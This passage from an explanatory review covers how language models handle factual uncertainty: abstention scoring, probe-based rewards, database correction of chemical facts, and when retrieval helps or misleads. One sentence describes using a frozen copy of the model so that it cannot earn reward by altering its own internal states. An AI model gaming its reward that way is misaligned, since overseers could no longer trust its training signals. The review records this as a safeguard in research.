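The shortfall is how far accuracy fell below the target, averaged over ten targets from 0 to 0.9. For a target *p*, the score is 1 − *p* for a right answer, −*p* for a wrong one and 0 for a refusal. Some of the training questions came from HotpotQA. The other two tests contain factual questions from outside the training set. SimpleQA Verified measures what a model can recall without search.

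On SimpleQA Verified, the score improved because the model refused more often, but its remaining answers were hardly more accurate. The shortfall of 0.368 implies that only about 9% of them were right, whatever the confidence target. So the model learned to refuse more hard questions without learning which ones it could answer. On mathematical problems, by contrast, refusals at first removed mostly wrong answers. He et al. suggest that errors on tests like SimpleQA more often come from missing facts, so a confidence target can do little to separate right answers from wrong ones.

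### Rewards from internal signals

Free prose is harder to grade than short answers because someone has to check every claim. In *Features as Rewards* (2026), Prasad, Watts and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire used signals inside Gemma 3 12B to reduce this work. Their questions called for long answers and covered biology, law, history and other subjects.

A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, first checked the claims in Gemma's answers using web search. The researchers trained probes on the results to find claims in the text and estimate from Gemma's internal states whether each was false. When a probe flags a claim, Gemma chooses whether to maintain, retract or correct it, then writes any retraction or correction. Two more probes, trained to imitate Gemini's grades, score the result, and Gemma is rewarded based on these scores. During training, these probes read a frozen copy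 of the original model, which makes it harder for Gemma to earn rewards by changing its internal states to suit them.

The complete system made 58% fewer false claims than the original Gemma. It includes probes that flag claims and a step that writes 32 versions of each revision and keeps one that scores well. The trained model on its own made only 10% fewer false claims. It made about as many claims as before, roughly 63 per answer, so the reduction didn't come from writing less. Another 35 points came from putting retractions and corrections into the text as Gemma wrote it, which seems to have made it more careful in the rest of the answer. The other 13 points came from the revisions themselves.

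The system flagged 56% of the trained model's false claims. It corrected 22% of these, retracted 36% and mishandled the other 42%. About 15% of the claims it flagged were not false. Gemini also did the final grading, so its consistent mistakes would not show up in the results, although the researchers checked samples by hand.

One experiment compared the probes with an ordinary self-check. The researchers had the original Gemma write 256 revisions of each flagged claim, then picked the best revision once by probe scores and once by Gemma's own grades from 1 to 10. The probes' choices succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often. Gemma's internal states therefore held information about its revisions that its grades did not reflect, though the probes had also learned from Gemini's web searches.

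### Where current models stand

AA-Omniscience, a factual recall test run by the company Artificial Analysis, counts wrong answers separately from refusals. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right. According to 2026 figures from the blog Live in the Future, three models were each about 57% accurate, but their hallucination rates were 86% for GPT-5.5, 36% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The table below gives these results as shares of all questions, along with the score per 100 questions if a wrong answer loses 3 points.

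| Model | Right | Wrong | Refused or partly answered | Score with *t* = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 6% | −54 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 57% | 15.5% | 27.5% | 10.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57% | 21.5% | 21.5% | −7.5 |

By the blog's figures, GPT-5.5 gives about 0.65 wrong answers for every right one. The blog reports about 1.5 because it divides 86 by 57, which are percentages of different totals. The figures are second-hand, and some are approximate. The blog's table doesn't show whether search was off, which matters because the test is meant to measure recall. All three companies have since announced newer models. If the figures are roughly right, models that recall about the same number of facts can differ greatly in how often they admit ignorance. Ordinary accuracy would give the three models about the same score, which is the weakness in scoring that Kalai and colleagues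 describe.

### Half-known facts

Refusal training works best when a model has stored nothing about a subject. In the Llama experiment, it was much less effective against errors that came from misleading associations. High refusal rates on made-up concepts or people therefore don't show that a model will refuse to name Brunel's hatter.

Facts that a model recalls only some of the time are also hard to label. Training PaLM 2-S on "maybe known" facts with their correct answers raised its accuracy on other such facts to 69.9%, compared with 60.1% after training only on highly known facts. Labelling these facts "I don't know" would therefore teach the model to withhold answers it could have learned to give more reliably, but labelling them as known leads to more wrong answers. GPT-5 may be too cautious in this way, since it denied knowing many economic figures that it could usually pick out of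 four options.

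## When retrieval is needed

A model can flag Pell's birth year as doubtful without having the right one. The flag is useful on its own, because the user can leave the year out or look it up. Correcting 1811 to 1814 requires the right year. If the model's weights don't hold that year, it has to come from retrieval, which means fetching outside text or database records for the model to use.

### A test in chemistry

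In *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*, Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026) measured flagging and repair separately, using facts from public databases. Many of their questions concerned molecular formulas, which list the atoms in a molecule (aspirin's is C₉H₈O₄). The name of a recent drug such as sotorasib gives little clue to its formula, so a model that hasn't stored the formula can hardly work it out.

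Researchers put 528 questions about molecules and crystals to four models, three times each. They sorted the compounds into four bands, from well known to rare or recent, by their record numbers in the chemical database PubChem. The models made no mistakes with the formulas of the best-known compounds, but 58% of the formulas they gave for the rarest band were wrong. Across all four bands, 22% were wrong. These figures leave out answers in which the researchers' program could not find a formula.

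Their correction procedure has four steps:

1. A program extracts the claims from a model's answer, such as a compound's name and the formula given for it.
2. It compares each claim with a database record.
3. If the two differ, it gives the model the recorded value and asks again.
4. It leaves all other claims alone.

They compared this with two closed-book procedures, Chain-of-Verification and self-critique, in which the model reviews and revises its own answer. The table also includes a compound's formation energy (the energy change when it forms from its elements) and a crystal's space group (its type of symmetry).

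| Share of given values that were wrong | Formulas | Formation energies | Space groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 22% | 31% | 6% |
| Self-critique | within 1 point of no check | 38% | within 1 point of no check |
| Chain-of-Verification | 19% | 30% | 6% |
| Correction from databases | 4% | 24% | no significant change |

When models criticised their own answers about formation energies, they corrected 35 wrong answers but made 55 correct ones wrong. Chain-of-Verification used four model calls per question and lowered formula errors by about three points, which Polat and colleagues treat as essentially no change. A small gain would be plausible, since the models may have learned a few formulas that they failed to recall the first time.

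Database correction helped most where a model had the most errors to fix. It cut the share of wrong formulas from 46% to 1% for Qwen3-235B and from 20% to 2% for DeepSeek v4 Pro. The changes for Claude Sonnet 5 (10% to 8%) and GPT-5.5 (1% to 0%) were not significant. On the half-lives of 63 radioactive isotopes, correction raised Claude Sonnet 5's share of right answers from 88% to 99% and GPT-5.5's from 82% to 93%, but Polat and colleagues call these gains only suggestive because they ran many tests.

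### Why a flag alone changes little

Polat and colleagues express the error rate after correction as

*e*₁ = *e*₀(1 − *rd*·*rp*) + (1 − *e*₀)·*φ*·*ρ*

where

- *e*₀ is the share of claims that are wrong before correction, and *e*₁ the share afterwards;
- *rd* is the share of wrong claims that the checker flags;
- *rp* is the share of flagged wrong claims that the model then gets right;
- *φ* is the share of right claims that the checker flags by mistake;
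- *ρ* is the share of those right claims that the model spoils when it answers again.

The first term covers wrong claims, which stay wrong unless the checker flags them and the model repairs them. The second covers right claims, which become wrong only if the checker flags them and the model introduces an error. For formulas, *e*₀ was 0.22, *rd* was 0.82 and *rp* was 0.97. With the second term, for false alarms, set to zero, the error rate after correction is 0.22 × (1 − 0.82 × 0.97), or 4.5%, close to the measured 4%.

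If the checker flags the same claims without supplying the formula, a model that never stored it will almost always be wrong again on its second attempt. With *rp* at 0.05, the error rate is 21.1%. Even a perfect detector, with *rd* at 1, would only lower it to 20.9%.

Without outside help, *rp* is higher for facts that a model has stored but failed to recall. In tests by Calderon and colleagues, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of these facts. At an *rp* of 0.5, the same flags would cut formula errors from 22% to 13%, but a flag doesn't show whether the model has stored the fact.

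The false-alarm term was small for formulas. Across 444 combinations of question and model, correction fixed 86 wrong answers and spoiled 6 right ones. The term matters more for a model that already has the right answers, because checking can then only do harm. On 35 physical constants, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 began with no errors, and correction lowered their scores to 94% and 97%. An out-of-date value in the reference database caused the drop, which disappeared once that value was replaced.

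### More detection, no more accuracy

The database program flagged only 19% of wrong formation energies while correction was running, which explains why correction helped so little. Polat and colleagues then added a second detector, which samples several answers from the model and flags a value when they disagree. Detection rose to about 94%, but the error rate stayed the same or got slightly worse.

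The new detector flagged 94% of Claude Sonnet 5's energies, including 94% of the correct ones, because the model's sampled values vary whether or not its answer is right. The detector also has no reference value to give the model, and only 46% of the values that models regenerated after a flag became correct.

The identity shows how these two problems can cancel the benefit of better detection. Suppose 31% of energies are wrong, and the detector flags 94% of the wrong values and 94% of the right ones. If the model corrects 46% of the flagged wrong values, the error rate falls by 13 percentage points. But the detector has flagged more than twice as many right values as wrong ones, so the gain disappears if the model makes 21% of those right values wrong.

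Disagreement was much more useful for finding wrong formulas. The researchers had expected models to repeat the same wrong formula for a rare compound, which would hide the error, but the models' answers varied. In the two rarest bands, the most common of eight sampled formulas accounted for only 21% of the samples on average, and the detector caught 86% of the errors. Pell's eight different birth years would be a similar sign of error. Choosing the best of eight answers couldn't correct the formula, because the right one was not among the samples. For formation energies, choosing the best of eight did work slightly better than database correction, with 21% wrong against 24%, probably because the models had seen many of those values.

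The table compares four detectors on the same formulas. The last two columns show the estimated results if a user deleted every flagged formula from a list of 100, 22 of which were wrong.

| Detector | Share of errors flagged | Share of flags that were errors | Right formulas deleted | Wrong formulas left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database check | 92% | 51% | 19 | 2 |
| A frontier model as judge, without tools | 71% | 86% | 3 | 6 |
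| Disagreement among eight answers | 85% | 40% | 28 | 3 |
| Semantic entropy of eight answers | 93% | 31% | 46 | 2 |

Removing entries that are flagged closed-book can therefore make a list much more accurate, but it also removes many correct entries. With the disagreement detector, about 6% of the remaining formulas would be wrong, but more than a third of the correct ones would be gone. The judge removed far fewer correct formulas, but it was a separate model and mostly had to catch mistakes by weaker ones. Qwen3-235B made more than half of all the errors in the study, and the judge may have stored formulas that Qwen3-235B hadn't.

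### When a search is worth its cost

The same reasoning gives a rule for deciding whether to search for a single claim. Suppose the claim is wrong with probability *e*. A search repairs a wrong claim with probability *r* and spoils a right one with probability *h*. If a wrong claim costs the user *L* and a search costs *C*, in money or time, the search is worthwhile when

*L*·(*e*·*r* − (1 − *e*)·*h*) > *C*

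The part in brackets is the expected gain in accuracy. Solving for *e* gives

*e* > (*C*/*L* + *h*) / (*r* + *h*)

A user might want Pell's birth year for a quiz, where an error is only five times as bad as having to search, or for a memorial plaque, where it is a thousand times as bad. In the table, searching turns a right answer into a wrong one 2% of the time.

| Use of the birth year | Chance that a search repairs an error | Search if the chance of error is above |
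|---|---|---|
| Quiz, good records | 80% | 27% |
| Quiz, poor records | 20% | never worth searching |
| Plaque, good records | 80% | 2.6% |
| Plaque, poor records | 20% | 9.5% |

When the records are good, a search for the year on the plaque is worthwhile even if the model is 95% sure of it. A search for the quiz question is not worthwhile when the records are poor, no matter how unsure the model is of the year. The rule slightly undervalues searching, because a search that finds nothing may still persuade the user to leave the year off the plaque.

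Searches are cheap. Polat and colleagues estimate that correction added about a third of a cent in model costs per answer, while generating eight answers and keeping the best added about three cents. The delay may matter more, since the fact-checking system in *ClaimCheck* (Putta, Devasier and Li, 2025) took 66 seconds per claim on a data-centre chip. When an error would be very serious, *C*/*L* is close to zero and the threshold is close to *h*/(*r* + *h*). The decision then depends on how often searching helps and how often it harms, and the price of the search hardly matters.

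Searching can also help a model a lot when it has stored little knowledge. On 500 claims that professional fact-checkers had examined, a model with four billion weights was right 52.0% of the time without evidence, while always answering "refuted" would have been right 61.0% of the time. With the search system that Putta and colleagues built around it, the model was right 76.4% of the time. A version with 32 billion weights scored 76.0% on a sample of 100 claims, so the larger model's extra knowledge seems to have added little once it could search.

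### Popularity as a trigger

The rule needs an estimate of *e*, the chance that the claim is wrong. In 2022, Mallen and colleagues based theirs on the subject's popularity. Their models did badly on questions about little-known subjects, but retrieved passages could mislead the models on questions about famous subjects that they would have answered correctly without retrieval. Mallen and colleagues therefore retrieved passages only when the subject's Wikipedia page views fell below a threshold.

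They set a separate threshold for each kind of fact, choosing the one that gave the highest accuracy on a set of practice questions. Separate thresholds matter because a model can often guess an obscure person's country but not an obscure film's director.

Page views measure how popular a subject is, not how well known each fact about it is. A system that uses them to decide when to search would therefore not look up who made Brunel's hat, and the model could make up a name. The system would also not look up the current holder of a well-known office, so the model could name someone who has left the post since its training cutoff.

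### Uncertainty as a trigger

Later systems decide whether to search based on how sure a model is about a particular claim. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) discusses FIRE, a 2025 system in which the model that judges a claim decides whether to request more searches based on its confidence. The system from Putta and colleagues always searches at least once. Its model then summarises the evidence and writes another search query if it judges that something is missing.

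*Uncertainty-Aware Web-Conditioned Scientific Fact-Checking* (Vinod and Erk, 2026) uses fixed score limits to decide when to search the web. A language model splits a scientific claim into facts of at most 25 words, and a program finds the most relevant passage in a supplied document for each one. A small checking model then scores how well the passage supports the fact. The system accepts facts that score 0.80 or more and rejects those that score 0.25 or less. For scores in between, it searches approved sites, such as PubMed and the World Health Organization, and scores the fact again with the new evidence. If that evidence conflicts with the supplied document, the system gives no verdict.

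Searching for only a minority of facts raised the F1 score on 300 biomedical claims from 62.0% to 66.7%. But the checker's score measures support from a document, so this result doesn't test a model's closed-book confidence. One could use P(True) the same way, searching only when it falls between two limits.

Such a system never looks up a claim that the model gets wrong with high confidence. For example, if the model assigns a probability of 0.9 to "Chicago" as Barack Obama's birthplace, the system doesn't search because 0.9 is above the upper limit. It can miss outdated facts and common misconceptions for the same reason.

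Suppose that 70 of a model's 100 errors come from ignorance and 30 from misleading associations. The trigger starts a search for 90% of the errors from ignorance and 30% of those from misleading associations, and searches correct 95% of the errors they reach. About 32 errors remain, and about 21 of them are confident errors from misleading associations.

High stakes make this worse. For the plaque, a search is worthwhile whenever the chance of error is above 2.6%, so skipping it safely requires a confidence estimate that is accurate to within a point or two. When Polat and colleagues tested models on chemical claims, the models' average stated confidence was 87%, but only 83% of the claims were right. The share of an answer's claims that passed the database checks better predicted whether the answer was right, but calculating that share requires consulting the database.

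A model that searches for every question doesn't need a way to decide when to search. When the researchers supplied the recorded formation energy with every question and told the models to restate it, 1% of answers were wrong or missing, compared with 33% under selective correction. Without the instruction to restate the value, 25% were wrong or missing, often because the models replied in prose that did not clearly state the number. These results assume a perfect search, since the supplied values came from the same records as the answer key.

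### Where records run out

The subjects a model has learned least about are often the ones that other sources cover least. In Saeed and Razniewski's encyclopedia experiment, a model wrote an article about the engineer Vannevar Bush, then articles about the subjects it had linked to, and so on. All ten sampled subjects one step from Bush had usable Wikipedia pages, but only 102 of 200 did at six steps. For subjects with a page, the share of claims that the page neither supported nor contradicted rose from 4% at one step to 43% at six, while the share it contradicted never rose above 2%.

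A search of 133 approved sites, including other encyclopedias, government sites and news agencies, found usable pages for 311 of 433 subjects that Wikipedia lacked, but those pages settled only 58% of the claims about them. A search for Pell would probably do worse, because few of these sites would hold a parish register or a county history.

*WILDHALLUCINATIONS* (Zhao, Goyal and colleagues, 2024) tested models on about 7,900 names that people had mentioned in conversations with a chatbot, 52% of which had no Wikipedia page. Three of the four search-equipped models made slightly fewer errors with search on, while the fourth did better with it off. These models are old, but the test was also easier than looking up Pell, because the researchers removed names with several meanings and names for which they found no usable web page.

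### The wrong record

A search can also return a record of something else with the same name. Polat and colleagues replaced their perfect lookup with a live one that searches by the substance's name. It found the right formula for all 141 molecules, but it found records for only 27 of 127 crystals, and 20 of those had the right space group. For example, rutile is one of several crystals with the formula of titanium dioxide. When asked about rutile, the lookup returned the most stable form in the database, which has a different space group. Models that received such poor evidence gave no value in more than half of their replies about crystals and formation energies.

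People and places have the same problem. Saeed and Razniewski acknowledge that their program for writing articles merges two subjects if the model uses exactly the same name for both, such as the German city of Dresden and an American town called Dresden. They describe this as a flaw in choosing what to write about, but their evidence search also uses only the subject's name, so it could plausibly confuse subjects in a similar way. If a search for the surveyor Josiah Pell found a brewer of the same name who was born in 1839, a checker could reject the surveyor's correct birth year of 1814.

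Even a record of the right thing may give a slightly different quantity from the one being checked. A band gap is the energy needed to free an electron in a material, and the database held computed values, which are usually lower than measured ones. The program flagged 116 band gaps as errors, but 107 of them were correct measurements. Once Polat and colleagues accepted either kind of value, the error rate fell from 35% to zero.

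### Silence is not a contradiction

Sources omit most facts about obscure people, so a checker that treats an omission as a contradiction will reject many true claims about them.

Saeed and Razniewski told their judge, a language model, to use "refuted" only when the evidence contains a statement that conflicts with the claim, and gave it worked examples. A program then changed 2.3% of the "refuted" verdicts to "insufficient" because the judge's explanations contained phrases such as "does not mention". A human annotator still disagreed with 18% of the remaining "refuted" verdicts based on Wikipedia and 30% of those based on other sites, although the second figure comes from only ten cases. The annotator agreed more often with the other two verdicts.

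### Evidence that makes verdicts worse

Irrelevant passages can make a model less accurate than no passages. Usmanova and colleagues gave two Llama models the same claims with and without passages that a standard search method retrieved. The table shows how much the passages changed accuracy, in percentage points.

| Source of the claims | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Fact-checkers' claims, checked against web pages | +21.6 | +6.8 |
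| Biomedical claims, checked against research abstracts | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Climate claims, checked against Wikipedia | +3.9 | +20.1 |
| Social media posts on climate, checked against research abstracts | −24.4 | −19.4 |

The social media posts use everyday words and the abstracts technical ones, so a search that matches words often misses the relevant papers. The first five results contained only about 6% of the relevant abstracts. The models had also done fairly well without evidence, partly because a post's wording can reveal its label. A simple classifier that saw only the posts did far better than chance. Usmanova and colleagues repeated the comparison with a closed frontier model, which also scored lower with retrieved evidence than with the claim alone.

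Replacing the retrieved passages with the correct ones raised the Llama models' accuracy by 14 to 22 points, depending on the model and the set of claims. On the fact-checkers' claims, an agent that searched repeatedly, in the style of FIRE, did better than a single search but far worse than models given the correct passages. A large part of the models' difficulty was therefore in finding the right passage.

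*CLAIMGATE* (Forcha, Kaje Kusumadhara and colleagues, 2026) shows what retrieval can do when the sources fit the claims being checked. The system listens to a conversation, picks out claims about the law or allergies, and retrieves passages from official rules. It labels each claim supported, contradicted or not covered, and counts calling a true claim false, or a false claim true, as a serious error.

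| Test | Accuracy without retrieval | Accuracy with retrieval | Serious errors without retrieval | Serious errors with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 141 claims about traffic stops | 59.6% | 80.1% | 20 | 5 |
| 148 claims about allergies | 56.1% | 87.8% | 20 | 5 |

The system gave a verdict on 72% of the traffic claims with retrieval and 68% without, so it didn't avoid serious errors by refusing to judge. But the test is weak evidence about rare facts, since the rules are public and the researchers wrote the claims themselves. They also used a model with only seven billion weights, and a larger one would probably make fewer errors without retrieval.

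The number of serious errors also depends on how the system uses the rules. The model has to restate the claim, quote the deciding words of one rule, and say whether the two match. A program then turns this into a verdict. When the model saw the same rules but gave the verdict directly, it made 13 serious errors on the traffic claims instead of 5, mostly by calling true negative claims, such as "police can't" or "you don't need", false. Supplying the correct rule every time raised accuracy to 85.8% but left 7 serious errors, so better searching alone would not have eliminated serious errors.

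### Repairing what follows from a claim

If retrieval corrects Pell's birth year from 1811 to 1814, the biography may still give his age at death as three years too high. Polat and colleagues tested the effect of such corrections on 52 tasks whose answers depend on a checkable fact, such as calculating a molecule's molar mass from its formula. The models were right 83% of the time without checking and 80% after only the underlying facts were corrected, a difference that could be chance. Most of the flagged claims had no bearing on the answer, and asking the models again made 8% of the right answers wrong.

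The researchers then had a program recalculate the final quantity from the verified fact and give the result to the model whenever it differed from the model's own answer. Accuracy rose to 90%. Nearly all of the gain came from Qwen3-235B, which went from 73% to 100%.
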